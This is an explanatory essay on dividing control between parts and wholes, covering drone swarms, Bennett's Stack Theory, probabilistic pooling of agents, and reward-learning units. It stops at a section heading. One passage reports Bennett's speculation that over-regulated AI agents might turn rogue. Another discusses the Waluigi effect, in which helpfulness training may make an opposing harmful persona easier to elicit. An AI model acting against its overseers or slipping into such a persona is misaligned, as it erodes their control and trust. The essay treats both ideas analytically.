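# How control is divided between the parts and the whole in self-organising systems

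## What does it mean for a part, or a whole, to have a policy?

In a self-organising system, order arises from the interactions of the parts, without a central or outside designer directing them. Flocks of starlings, ant colonies, embryos and brains are the usual examples, and engineers now build robot swarms and groups of AI agents in a similar way. Each part responds to its surroundings, yet the whole can behave like a single agent. Biologists, roboticists and AI researchers therefore all ask how much control lies with the parts, how much lies with the whole, and what keeps the two from conflicting.

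Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, describes two ways to coordinate a swarm of drones. A programmer can have one drone plan the movements of all the others, or write a rule by which each drone works out its movements with its neighbours. The two swarms may look the same from the ground as long as every drone keeps flying. If the planning drone crashes, the first swarm stops coordinating, but losing any one drone would not stop the second from doing so.

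Bennett offers this as an aid to intuition, not as empirical proof. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures*, simulated something close to it. In most runs, 34 drones had to form a picture in the air, such as a star or a heart, with one position for each drone. No drone had a count of the others, and a drone that crashed sent no message to signal its failure. Each drone claimed a position, renewed its claim at every time step and passed on the claims it had received to its neighbours. Claims faded unless they were renewed, so a crashed drone's position soon looked free and a survivor could take it. When Horaira destroyed half the swarm, the survivors restored a sparser version of the picture in 96 to 100 per cent of runs under normal conditions.

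The drones succeeded in large part because their claims faded. In the harshest setting, where half of all radio messages were lost, a rival leaderless controller whose claims never expired formed the picture in 5 per cent of runs. When its claims expired and drones could then bid again, it formed the picture in 89 per cent.

Horaira also ran a central planner, which had every drone's location and recomputed the whole assignment after each loss. It was faster, but only slightly in normal conditions, where it took a median of 95 time steps to form the picture and the leaderless swarm took 104. However, the planner had no communication overhead and was not itself a drone that could be lost. The comparison therefore shows how much central control helps while the centre survives. It does not test what happens when the leader crashes, so Bennett's point about that still rests on argument.

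A system can have a leader and still survive losing it. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) built a swarm of flying and wheeled robots in which every robot starts as its own leader and can hand supervisory power to another. This forms a hierarchy with one "brain" robot at the top. Sensor readings travel up the hierarchy and instructions travel down, always between neighbours. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and continues the same mission. Zhu and colleagues brought leaders back because leaderless swarms can be slow to reach a decision and are hard to design, since the programmer writes rules for single robots but wants a result from the group.

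### Policies, scales and control

A policy is a rule that maps what a system senses to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, the standard notation for this rule is π(a|s), the probability that an agent takes action *a* when the world is in state *s*. *From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the same notation for cells and tissues. Bennett uses the word "policy" more broadly, for any program that turns inputs into outputs.

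The leaderless drone's rule for choosing a position fits either usage. A drone without a position picks position *k* with a probability proportional to

(1 − τₖ)^α × (1 / (1 + dₖ/d₀))^β × e^(−γρₖ/M)

Here τₖ is the remaining strength of the last claim on the position, dₖ is the drone's distance from it, and ρₖ is its rank by importance among all M positions. The constant d₀ sets the distance scale, and α, β and γ set how much each factor counts. The controller favours positions that look free, near and important. A claim loses half its strength with each half-life that passes without renewal, and after about seven half-lives the controller treats it as zero. The element of chance mattered little. Horaira found that a controller that always took the best-scoring position did at least as well in the harshest conditions.

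A policy also covers situations that have not yet come up. Bennett points out that several policies can fit the same history but give different outputs for a new input. Drones from his two swarms could fly identical paths for an hour, and their different rules would show only if the leader was lost. An observer usually has to change something and watch the result to find out what policy a part has.

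The collective policy is the mapping from situation to behaviour that the whole shows when its parts act together. For Horaira's swarm it is roughly this: if K drones remain, fill the K most important positions. No drone follows that rule, and none could, since no drone has the number K. (Bennett also gives the term a stricter formal meaning, a policy that is correct for every part at once, which the next section takes up.)

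In *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues (2020) credit the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby with coining the term "self-organizing system" in 1947. They acknowledge that it has no agreed formal definition, because people disagree about what counts as a system, as organisation and as a self. They recommend using it when an observer sees a pattern at a higher scale and also wants to understand what happens at a lower one. A scale is a level of organisation, such as cell, organ, organism or colony, and the choice of scale changes the description. For example, an embryo's growth is an interaction between individuals if one starts from the cells, but an internal process if one starts from the organism.

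By this definition, Horaira's drones are a mixed case. A person loaded the picture into every drone, and an optimiser tuned seventeen parameters before the flight. The swarm organises for itself only the assignment of drones to positions and the repair of that assignment after a loss.

Control means that one thing determines or limits what another does, in order to reach some target. A thing can also control itself. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) starts from the common view that living things have a special causal power over themselves, which lets them take the initiative and act with some independence of their surroundings. A whole and its parts can also control each other. Bennett gives the example of a society with laws. The laws exert control from above by giving people reasons to act in some ways and avoid others, and people exert control from below through whatever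 they do within those limits.

### Handing down work and handing down control

A system can divide its work among many parts without giving any of them control. Bennett's example is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in present AI systems. An engineer can divide a computation among thousands of GPUs, but a GPU removed from the system does not go on pursuing the system's objective, or any objective at all. A living cell has a share of the control as well as the work, because it regulates itself. Seifert and colleagues recount that skin cells, once free of their neighbours' influence, can assemble into small moving bodies called xenobots.

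In social policy, control can vary while the resources, which here take the place of work, stay fixed. Bennett notes that food stamps and a basic income could give the same amount to the same households, but food stamps leave the households fewer decisions about how to use it.

Removing a part and watching it is a useful but rough test. A cell that relies on its neighbours for nutrients may die on its own even if it regulated a lot while in place. Control also comes in degrees, as Bennett stresses, since even a chip holds data that change while it runs.

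Control can also be divided by type of decision. In Horaira's experiments every drone, including those under the central planner, ran its own filter to avoid collisions. The planner decided where each of its drones should go, while the drone decided how far it could safely move at the next step. In the swarm that Zhu and colleagues built, a robot with orders to move in one direction can steer around a small obstacle on its own and then return to its orders. Calling either system simply "centralised" would leave out the decisions that individual robots make.

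### Three meanings of "aligned"

Once parts have their own policies, one can ask whether those policies are aligned with the whole. People use "aligned" for at least three different relations.

The parts may have the same goal. All of Horaira's drones carry the same picture and the same ranking of positions, and their rules don't favour any drone over another.

The parts may instead have different goals and still act compatibly. Seifert and colleagues discuss a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Skin cells in the paw touch the lever and gut cells receive the food, but no single cell has experienced both events, and the memory that links them belongs to the rat. A gut cell can regulate its own chemistry, without any goal that concerns levers, while the rat presses the lever to get food.

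Each part may also do best for itself by serving the whole. A driver who cares only about getting home will stop at a red light if the risk of a crash and the threat of a fine make stopping the better choice. Laws work partly by changing which choice is best for the individual.

In practice, one of these relations can hold without another. Two drones with the same goal can claim the same position, and the goal doesn't determine which should leave. Horaira had to add a rule that gives the position to the drone with a clearly stronger claim, or otherwise to the closer drone, with an identity number breaking any remaining tie. Both drones must reach the same decision, since otherwise both might leave or both might stay. Actions may also remain compatible only while conditions stay the same. If the fine disappears and the road is empty, the driver may go through the light.

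For parts and wholes, the most useful definition is that the parts' own policies produce, and keep producing, behaviour that serves the collective's goal. Compatible actions are enough to produce this behaviour, but sustaining it requires something more, which might be a common goal or the right incentives. Because the definition does not require the parts to represent the collective's goal, it can apply to cells as well as to people.

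### Is a cell's policy only a manner of speaking?

Some philosophers think that a neuron has no plans and that talk of its "goals" or "decisions" is metaphor. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) defend such talk but set out the main objections to it in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*. Fred Adams argues that its users equivocate, stretching words like "learning" and "memory" to cover cells without showing that cells do what the words originally meant. For Adams, cognition proper needs internal states that represent something, that represent it under one aspect and not another (as a person may recognise the morning star without realising that it is also the evening star), and that can be mistaken. Carrie Figdor argues that functions evolved together with the structures that carry them out, so a similar role in a distant lineage does not show that the same function is present. Loy and colleagues also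 reviewed the experimental evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms and found clear limits, and some results did not replicate.

The reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. People do this with chess programs, because asking which move would help the program win is far easier than tracing its code.

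Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, treats the stance as a question for experiment, to be settled by finding which way of dealing with a system gives the most prediction and control for the least knowledge and effort. A mechanical clock changes its behaviour only if someone alters the mechanism. A thermostat can be controlled by changing the set temperature, without knowing how the heating reaches it. Animals respond to rewards and punishments, and human beings can also respond to an argument. Levin calls this range the axis of persuadability and holds that neither a system's material nor its origin fixes its place on it. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams does not improve prediction, while treating an animal as clockwork leaves the experimenter to micromanage it endlessly.

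Horaira's swarm would pass a modest version of this test. Someone who has the target picture can predict roughly where the survivors will settle after a loss, without following any radio messages. Few people would conclude that the swarm has a mind, and the critics are right that a description can be very useful and still leave open whether anything in the system represents a goal. Levin does not accept that there is a sharp line between systems that represent goals and systems that don't. He thinks they differ only in how much it helps to include goals in a model of them, and Chis-Ciure and Levin add that the answer depends on the observer. They also try to answer Adams on his own terms with the planarian, a flatworm that regrows lost parts. Its tissues hold a rewritable electrical pattern that corresponds to the number of heads the worm will grow if injured, which can differ from the number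 it has now. The pattern is at least a candidate for a state that stands for something absent, though Adams could still ask whether it represents the heads or merely causes them. Levin himself says that biologists can pursue his hypotheses about how cells cooperate without accepting his wider view of minds.

We can use the word "policy" without settling most of this dispute, because it implies only an input-output rule, not a mind. A neuron has a policy if its output depends in some regular way on its input, which an experimenter can check by changing the input and recording the output. It doesn't have to meet any of Adams's three requirements. A mousetrap also has a policy in this sense, so saying that something has one tells us very little about it. Saying that a neuron seeks reward, or that a tissue aims at a certain shape, is a much stronger claim. It requires evidence that the description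 helps us predict something we would miss with an account of the mechanism alone.

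## When is there one policy that suits every part?

Horaira's drones all follow the same rule because one person wrote it for them. Nobody wrote a rule for cells or neurons, so it isn't obvious that any one policy would suit all the parts of a body or a brain. In Bennett's account, each part has a set of policies that are correct for it, and a collective needs at least one policy that belongs to every set. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, instead use preferences that can be strong or weak, and ask whether every part does better in the group than alone.

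### Tasks, policies and weakness

Bennett's framework, Stack Theory, starts from the states that the world can be in. Bennett calls a set of states, such as all those in which it is light, a "program". A program works like a yes-or-no fact. A body can register or bring about only some facts, and these make up its vocabulary. A statement is a combination of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold at once. A completion of a statement keeps all of its facts and may add more.

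Suppose a cell's vocabulary has four facts: light, dark, moving and resting. It is always either light or dark, and the cell is always either moving or resting. This vocabulary allows nine statements: one empty, four with a single fact and four with two.

A task consists of some inputs and the outputs that count as correct for them, where every output is a completion of an input. If the input is {light} and the only correct output is {light, moving}, the cell's task is to move when it is light. A policy is also a statement, and it acts as a filter, because the cell may choose only outputs that complete both the input and the policy. A policy π is correct for a task with inputs I and correct outputs O if

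Ext(I) ∩ Ext(π) = O

Here Ext, short for "extension", means the set of all completions. A correct policy therefore lets through every correct output and no wrong ones.

Two policies are correct for this cell, {moving} and {light, moving}. They give the same result whenever it is light. In the dark, a cell with the policy {moving} moves, while a cell with the policy {light, moving} has no permitted output. The policy {moving} has three completions: itself, {light, moving} and {dark, moving}. The policy {light, moving} has only itself. Bennett calls the number of completions a policy's weakness, so {moving} is the weaker of the two. Weakness is an advantage here because a weaker policy leaves more open.

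Weakness differs from simplicity, which depends on how briefly a policy can be written down. A short policy can still commit its owner to a great deal. Bennett compares a weak policy to a hammer, which can also be used as a weapon or a paperweight. The comparison is about how many jobs the tool can do, not how long its description is.

### Where the parts' policies overlap

Write Π₁ for the set of policies that are correct for part 1, Π₂ for those that are correct for part 2, and so on. For a collective of m parts, the set of shared policies is

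Π = Π₁ ∩ Π₂ ∩ … ∩ Πₘ

The collective has an identity, in Bennett's sense, if this set is not empty.

In an organ made of two cells, policies a, b and c might be correct for cell 1, and c and d for cell 2. Only c is correct for both, so the cells can act as one organ if they both follow it. If the environment becomes harsher and rules out c, cell 1 still has a and b and cell 2 still has d, but no policy suits both. Bennett calls such a system over-constrained. Whatever keeps functioning must have fewer parts, so one of the two cells has to be dropped.

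An order from above can have the same effect as a harsh environment. If an organisation forbids c, it leaves its members with the same two sets, {a, b} and {d}. Bennett models too little delegation this way, with the whole removing options from its parts until their sets no longer overlap. He calls the resulting splintering "cancer-like", but says he means this purely as an analogy.

The theory doesn't predict which cell leaves. Suppose the organ had a third cell, for which b, c and d were correct. Once c is gone, cells 1 and 3 could continue together on b, or cells 2 and 3 on d, and nothing in the sets favours either pair.

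Parts can share a policy and still act differently. Every drone in a swarm can follow the policy "claim a free position near you" while flying to a different place. Whether the policies overlap can also depend on the vocabulary. Suppose one cell must move when it is light and another must rest when it is dark. No single policy is correct for both if the vocabulary has only the facts "light", "dark", "moving" and "resting", but a shared policy can exist if it also has one fact that covers "light and moving, or dark and resting". Bennett therefore says only that an over-constrained system has no common policy at that level of abstraction.

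### The argument for delegation

In an earlier version of the paper, Bennett's case for delegation rested on three proofs, two of which concern learning. A learner sees a small task and has to choose a policy that will also be correct for a larger task that contains it. Several policies usually fit the small task equally well, so the learner needs a way to choose among them.

The first proof shows that choosing the weakest one gives the best chance of success. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) has a later statement of it. Let U be all the statements that are not completions of any input so far. If every subset of U is equally likely to supply the further correct outputs, the chance that π is correct for the larger task is

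2^|Ext(π) ∩ U| / 2^|U|

The vertical bars mean "the number of members in". For the cell that moves in the light, U has six members. The policy {moving} permits two of them and {light, moving} permits none, so the formula gives chances of 4 in 64 and 1 in 64.

The formula is slightly generous. It counts every case in which the policy permits all the new correct outputs, but a correct policy must also exclude the wrong ones. By that stricter standard {moving} succeeds in three of the 64 cases, which is still more than one. (An earlier published proof had a different counting error, which Bennett credits Nora Belrose with spotting. He says that correcting it did not change the result.)

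The second proof shows that some weakness is necessary. If the larger task has ten correct outputs and a policy permits only six in total, the policy cannot be correct for that task.

Bennett then applies this reasoning to parts and wholes. An organ's task contains the tasks of its cells, so a cell's policy is more likely to suit the organ too if it is weaker.

The third proof concerns layers, such as cells, organs and organisms. Once a lower layer settles on a policy, the completions that policy leaves open become the vocabulary of the layer above. If the lower layer settles on {moving}, the layer above has three facts and can form six consistent statements. With {light, moving}, the layer above has one fact and can form only two statements, one of them empty. In the earlier version, Bennett concluded that more adaptability above requires a weaker policy below.

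The revision of February 2026 replaces this with an explicit limit, which Bennett calls the Law of the Stack. He defines the utility of a task, ε, as the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of its correct outputs. The law is

ε + |O| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|

where ε and O belong to the upper layer and π is the policy of the layer below. The left side is just the weakness of the upper layer's weakest correct policy. The proof counts possibilities. A policy with k completions gives the next layer at most k facts, and k facts can form at most 2ᵏ statements.

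The inequality sets only an upper limit on the upper layer's utility, and that limit is often very high. A lower-layer policy with 20 completions allows the layer above more than a million statements. Bennett writes that raising the upper layer's utility requires weakening the lower layer's policy, but this follows from the inequality only when a system has reached the limit. A system far below the limit might become more adaptable in other ways. A weak lower-layer policy also doesn't guarantee adaptability in the upper layer, which may still have no correct policy.

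The revision also connects weakness to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things persist by minimising a quantity related to surprise. If all the futures in which a system survives are equally likely, as Bennett assumes, free energy equals log₂ of the number of those futures minus log₂ of the number that the system's policy keeps open. With eight viable futures, a policy that keeps two open has a free energy of 2 bits, and one that keeps all eight open has a free energy of zero. Keeping free energy low at one layer therefore requires enough slack in the layer beneath. Much of this result comes from the assumption of equal likelihood, which makes free energy a measure of how many futures stay open, nearly the same thing that weakness already measured.

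Bennett recommends delegating control as far as possible and constraining the parts only as much as the collective task requires. He would keep some constraints, since a completely decentralised economy would have no coordination. His model of a good constraint is a maze containing a slime mould, which normally spreads in all directions. The walls block some routes, and the organism finds the shortest path through the rest.

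Formal delegation may also not be enough. In the earlier version, Bennett speculated about an economy in which resources end up with a few people. Everyone else is free to decide but has few resources to act on their decisions, so delegating the work has not distributed control. He also suggested that tight regulation of AI agents could over-constrain them and cause the rogue behaviour it was meant to prevent, though only evidence from working AI systems could test this. The revision is more cautious about AI in general, and limits the comparison with biology to how efficiently the now-dominant kinds of AI system adapt.

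### What the overlap leaves out

Bennett's claim that only the weakest policies of each cell will also be in the overlap is too strong, because his own definitions allow a counterexample. Suppose that cell 1, as before, must move when it is light, and cell 2 must be in the light when it moves. The correct policies for cell 1 are {moving} and {light, moving}, and for cell 2 they are {light} and {light, moving}. The only policy they share is {light, moving}, which is the least weak policy for each, so if both cells choose their weakest policy, neither chooses the shared one. The first proof is about averages over all possible larger tasks, but a real organ has to deal with one particular task.

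Another gap is that the theory takes correctness as given. Bennett suggests that natural selection determines it for organisms, but the mathematics works with any list of correct outputs. We can use it to work out what follows from a given list, but not to establish whether a policy is correct for a cell.

The theory also treats each policy as either correct or incorrect for a part, so it can't represent a part's incentive to choose one correct policy over another. Suppose a and c are both correct for cell 1, but it would get twice as much food by following a. The overlap is still {c}, so the organ is still possible by Bennett's test, but the cell may not stay with c. For the same reason, the theory can't represent a part that exploits the others while remaining correct by its own standard. Bennett acknowledges a related limit, that his framework leaves the accumulation of resources implicit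 and doesn't follow a system as it changes over time.

Even when some policies suit every part, the parts may not all choose the same one. If c and e both suit two cells, one may settle on c and the other on e. Horaira's drones had a similar problem when two of them claimed the same position, and they needed a tie-breaking rule.

All of these results are theoretical. Bennett cites experiments in which a learner that preferred weak policies did better than one that preferred short ones, in the best cases several times better. But those experiments compared ways for a single learner to choose a policy, and didn't test the claim that matters here, that groups of parts with weaker policies hold together longer.

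### Parts that gain by joining

Lee and colleagues use degrees of preference, whereas Bennett uses a yes or a no. They treat each part as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. If part i gives outcome o a high probability Pᵢ(o), it both expects and favours that outcome. This idea comes from active inference, an approach closely tied to the free energy principle. In active inference, an agent acts to bring about what it predicts. For example, an agent that likes cats would give a high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

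The value of an outcome to a part is the logarithm of the probability the part gives it, log Pᵢ(o). Lee and colleagues chose this measure because developers train most neural networks, including language models, to maximise the log-probability of their training data. With natural logarithms, an outcome with probability 0.6 is worth −0.51 and one with probability 0.0001 is worth −9.21. Values closer to zero are better.

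The parts form a whole by pooling their distributions. In linear pooling the whole takes a weighted average,

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

and in logarithmic pooling it takes a weighted product and rescales it:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β are non-negative and sum to 1, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two parts with equal weights, logarithmic pooling means multiplying the two probabilities of each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling.

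Linear pooling amounts to picking one part at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling gives every part something close to a veto, because an outcome gets a low probability in the product if any part assigns it a probability near zero. Averaging the parts' values and converting the average back into probabilities gives the same result as logarithmic pooling. Lee and colleagues point out that many neural networks perform this same operation when they add up their components' scores in the last layer before turning them into probabilities.

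A part gains by joining if it expects more value under the pooled distribution P than under its own:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

E_P is the average over outcomes with the probabilities in P. A positive Δᵢ means that part i gains, and if Δᵢ is positive for every part, the benefit is unanimous. An equivalent formula helps to show where the gain comes from:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P departs from Pᵢ. A part gains when the pool's distribution is more concentrated than the part's own, provided the pool doesn't put much probability where the part puts almost none.

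### Why a shared first choice is not enough

Two small cases show how these forces balance. In both, the parts have equal weights, and each gives their shared first choice a probability of 0.6. One part's second choice is the outcome that the other almost rules out.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | (0.6, 0.3999, 0.0001) | (0.6, 0.399, 0.001) |
| Part 2 | (0.6, 0.0001, 0.3999) | (0.6, 0.001, 0.399) |
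| Logarithmic pool | (0.979, 0.010, 0.010) | (0.938, 0.031, 0.031) |
| Each part's expected score alone | −0.674 | −0.680 |
| Each part's expected score in the pool | −0.605 | −0.723 |

Both parts gain from joining the pool in case A, and both lose in case B. Either part would get its best possible score, log 0.6 (−0.511), if the first choice were certain. The possibility of other outcomes lowers the score. In case A, the second choice lowers each part's score by 0.162 when the part acts alone, but by only 0.004 in the pool, where the first choice is far more likely. The reduction from the outcome that the part almost rules out grows by less, from 0.001 to 0.090, so each part scores higher in the pool. In case B, the reduction from the second choice falls from 0.163 to 0.013, but the reduction from the rejected outcome grows by more, from 0.006 to 0.200, so each part scores lower.

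A shared policy suits the parts with stronger aversions because each part has a near-veto over the outcome it rejects. If one part makes that outcome ten times less probable, the outcome's probability in the pool falls to about a third of what it was, while the penalty if it does occur grows by only a third. In this example, the loss becomes a gain when the part's probability for the outcome falls to just under 0.0005.

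That number is not a general threshold. Two parts with probabilities of 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, again with opposite second and third choices, improve from −0.333 alone to −0.204 in the pool. They give their third choice no less probability than the parts in case B do, but they give their first choice much more.

Case B has a policy that suits both parts. If the whole always chose the first outcome, each part would score −0.511, which is better than it does alone or in the pool. Logarithmic pooling doesn't produce that policy because it keeps some of the weight each part gives its second choice. A shared first choice therefore guarantees that some joint policy benefits both parts, but not that logarithmic pooling will produce it.

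### When nobody can pool without a loser

With only two possible outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that two parts with different probabilities cannot pool logarithmically so that one gains and neither loses. Let xᵢ be the probability that part i gives the first outcome, and x the probability that the pool gives it. Then

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

The logarithm is positive if the part favours the first outcome and negative if it favours the second. So a part gains only when the pool favours that part's preferred outcome more strongly than the part does. The pool always lies between the two parts, so they can't both gain.

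Suppose the parts give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The equal-weight pool gives it 0.786, so the first part gains 0.075 and the second loses 0.250. Both would gain if the whole always chose the first outcome. If the parts favour opposite outcomes, both lose under the equal-weight pool, and no joint policy can benefit both.

Linear pooling leaves at least one part worse off, for any number of outcomes, unless the parts are identical. Lee and colleagues prove this by adding up the gains of all the parts, weighted by β, and showing that the total is negative. An average of different distributions is more spread out than the distributions are on average, so the whole is less decisive than its parts, and it also departs from each of them. In case A the linear pool is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and each part's score falls from −0.674 to −2.33, mostly because an outcome to which it gives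 almost no probability now happens a fifth of the time.

With three or more outcomes and logarithmic pooling, unanimous benefit becomes possible for any number of parts. Lee and colleagues prove this for n parts using an example with n + 1 outcomes. Every part is almost certain of one common outcome, gives a small probability ε to a private outcome of its own, and gives only εⁿ⁺¹ to each of the other parts' private outcomes. These very low probabilities remove almost all of the private outcomes' probability in the pool, so the common outcome becomes close to certain. When ε is small enough, each part gains more from this certainty than it loses from the others' remaining influence. The result holds for any weights as long as no part has all of the weight, although how small ε must be depends on the weights.

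If a distribution can be divided into parts that all gain from pooling, so can every distribution sufficiently close to it. But some sets of parts can't all gain, whatever positive weights they are given. Identical parts gain nothing by pooling, because the pool is the same as each of them. Lee and colleagues show that parts that differ only very slightly from the pool can't all gain either.

These results depend on treating what a part expects as what it wants. In this model, a part that gives its favourite outcome a 60 per cent chance counts as better off if the group gives it 98 per cent, whereas a weather forecaster would not benefit from the same change to a forecast of rain. The test also compares membership with a hypothetical situation in which the part gets its own distribution, which makes sense for an animal that could leave its group but less so for a neuron that can't act without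 its neighbours. It doesn't check whether a part that gains by joining might gain even more by misrepresenting its preferences.

### Parts within parts

A body has organs, which have cells, so a theory of parts and wholes should work at more than one level. Lee and colleagues show that a part can be replaced by subparts without changing the pool if the subparts' weights add up to the part's weight and their pooled distribution matches the part's distribution. However, a pool that benefited every part before the replacement may not benefit every subpart after it.

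Take part 1 from case A, with its probabilities of 0.6, 0.3999 and 0.0001. It is exactly what results, apart from rounding, when two subparts with these probabilities pool with equal weights:

- subpart X: (0.333, 0.6665, 0.0002)
- subpart Y: (0.818, 0.182, 0.00005)

The pool with part 2 stays at (0.979, 0.010, 0.010) because the group as a whole hasn't changed. Subpart Y gains from the pool, rising from −0.475 to −0.317. Subpart X falls from −0.638 to −1.170 because it favours the second outcome, which the group almost never produces. Part 1 still gains overall because it averages over the disagreement between its subparts.

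Lee and colleagues compare this to a person whose goals fit those of a productive group but whose desire to sleep does not. Bennett defines an organ's set as the overlap of its cells' sets, so a policy that every organ shares is also correct for every cell. With the gains that Lee and colleagues measure, however, a part may gain while one of its subparts loses, so an observer has to check for gains at each level separately.

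Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution in which every outcome has a probability above zero can be split into any number of distinct subparts, for any weights of which at least two are positive. This makes the theory flexible, but it also makes a successful split weak evidence that the system really has those parts. An observer who can write a network's behaviour as a pool of five agents can also write it as a pool of six different ones. Showing that a particular set of parts exists would take evidence from inside the system.

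### Personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the rival of Nintendo's Luigi. The term refers to reports that training a language model to be helpful, for example, can make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. Here the parts are personas. If training gives more weight to a benevolent "Luigi" persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, something has to offset the change. Under their general inequality, the offset can come from more weight on personas that oppose Luigi or less weight on others that resemble it.

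They then draw a stronger conclusion about a model with a single opposing persona, "Waluigi", that if no persona on Luigi's side loses weight, Waluigi's weight must rise. These conditions can't all hold, because changes in weight have to cancel out. If Luigi gains weight and no persona on its side loses any, Waluigi has to lose weight. The general inequality doesn't have this problem, but it also doesn't imply that an opposing persona must always gain weight.

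Another theorem covers training that may move the model only a limited distance. To a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the chance of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone does. Lee and colleagues present both theorems as a theoretical baseline. They use "persona" for a component of the mathematics, which need not match any circuit or character inside a trained model.

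## Can artificial neurons that each seek reward learn one joint behaviour?

Bennett's theory and the one by Lee and colleagues both start from parts that already have policies. Neither explains how parts could acquire policies that fit together. Artificial neural networks are useful for studying this because an experimenter can choose the learning rule of every part and record everything it does. An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and produces an output that depends on the total. A network learns by changing its weights.

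Most networks learn by backpropagation. An algorithm measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Units can also learn by trial and error. Each varies its output at random, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat outputs that came before high rewards. What the units learn then depends largely on which reward each one receives.

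### From the hedonistic neuron to a shared reward

Klopf (1972), in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, arrived at the idea that neurons may be hedonists by comparing brains to societies. Both are networks built mainly from one kind of element, spread memory over many elements, and can recover lost functions after many elements have died. He reasoned that if neurons are like people, and people aim at happiness, as Aristotle held, then perhaps neurons do too. He admitted that this reasoning was less than rigorous, but said he pursued it because it seemed to explain experimental results.

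In Klopf's theory, a neuron's pleasure is depolarisation, the change in voltage that brings it closer to firing, and its pain is hyperpolarisation, the opposite change. If a neuron fires and more excitation reaches it within about a second, the excitatory connections that made it fire grow stronger. If inhibition reaches it instead, the inhibitory connections that were active when it fired grow stronger. Over time, the neuron comes to fire when firing brings it more excitation. Klopf also believed that a depolarising neuron literally is an elementary pleasure, but the learning rule does not depend on that claim.

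A neuron that gains excitation does not necessarily help the animal. To address this, Klopf proposed that the brain is wired so that the limbic system and hypothalamus send general excitation to a central command area when the animal's behaviour is restoring its internal balance, and inhibition when it is not. His book *The Hedonistic Neuron* followed in 1982. Its preface, quoted in a 1983 review in the *ACM SIGART Bulletin*, says that the theory remained undemonstrated and would need difficult experiments on single neurons.

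Later researchers gave every unit the same reward. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2020) traces this step to Andrew Barto, who showed in 1985, partly in work with P. Anandan, that a team of units could learn from a single broadcast reward signal. In 1992 Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE, a special case of Barto and Anandan's learning rule, and proved that a team of units using it follows the gradient of the average reward, the direction of change in the weights that raises that reward fastest.

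### Why one shared reward can train every unit

The proof is short. Suppose a network of n units is in a situation s. Unit i receives an input xᵢ, which may include the outputs of earlier units, and produces an output uᵢ with probability πᵢ(uᵢ|xᵢ). The unit's weights, θᵢ, determine this probability. Once all the units have produced their outputs, the network acts and every unit receives the same reward R.

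The probability of a whole pattern of outputs, u, is the product of the units' probabilities:

P(u|s) = π₁(u₁|x₁) × π₂(u₂|x₂) × … × πₙ(uₙ|xₙ)

The expected reward, J, is the average of R over all situations and patterns, weighted by their probabilities. Changing θᵢ changes J only by making some patterns more likely and others less likely. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm,

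∂J/∂θᵢ = E[R × ∂log P(u|s)/∂θᵢ]

where E is the average over many trials. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and only one term in this sum contains θᵢ. The other terms disappear from the derivative, leaving

∂J/∂θᵢ = E[R × ∂log πᵢ(uᵢ|xᵢ)/∂θᵢ]

The unit can estimate the right-hand side from its own input, its own output and the reward, without information about what the other units did or how the network is wired. If every unit takes a small step along its own estimate, then on average the combined step follows the gradient of the whole network's expected reward.

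For a unit that either fires (uᵢ = 1) or stays silent (uᵢ = 0), the usual version of the rule changes the weight on input xⱼ by

α × R × (uᵢ − pᵢ) × xⱼ

where pᵢ is the unit's probability of firing and α sets the size of the step. Chung (2023), in *Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration*, points out that the average of R × (uᵢ − pᵢ) is the covariance between the reward and the unit's firing. If rewards tend to be higher when the unit fires, it learns to fire more often in response to that input.

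The parts can be more complex than simple neurons. In 2011, Philip Thomas and Barto introduced "coagents", short for conjugate agents, which are learners of any size that jointly choose the actions of one larger agent. Each coagent treats the others as part of its environment, which therefore changes whenever they learn. Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, proved that this approach still works if each coagent's update is an unbiased estimate of its own gradient and all the estimates come from the same fixed set of weights. The proof published in 2011 covered only two coagents and left out a step. The new one also covers networks with loops and coagents that act at different times or speeds. *Coagent Networks Revisited* (2020) reports that a similar theorem applies to any agent whose decisions can be broken down into random policies that share one source of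 reward.

These theorems give the average direction of learning. They don't establish how many trials it takes to distinguish that direction from the noise, or guarantee that following it leads to the best joint behaviour.

### Why large teams learn slowly

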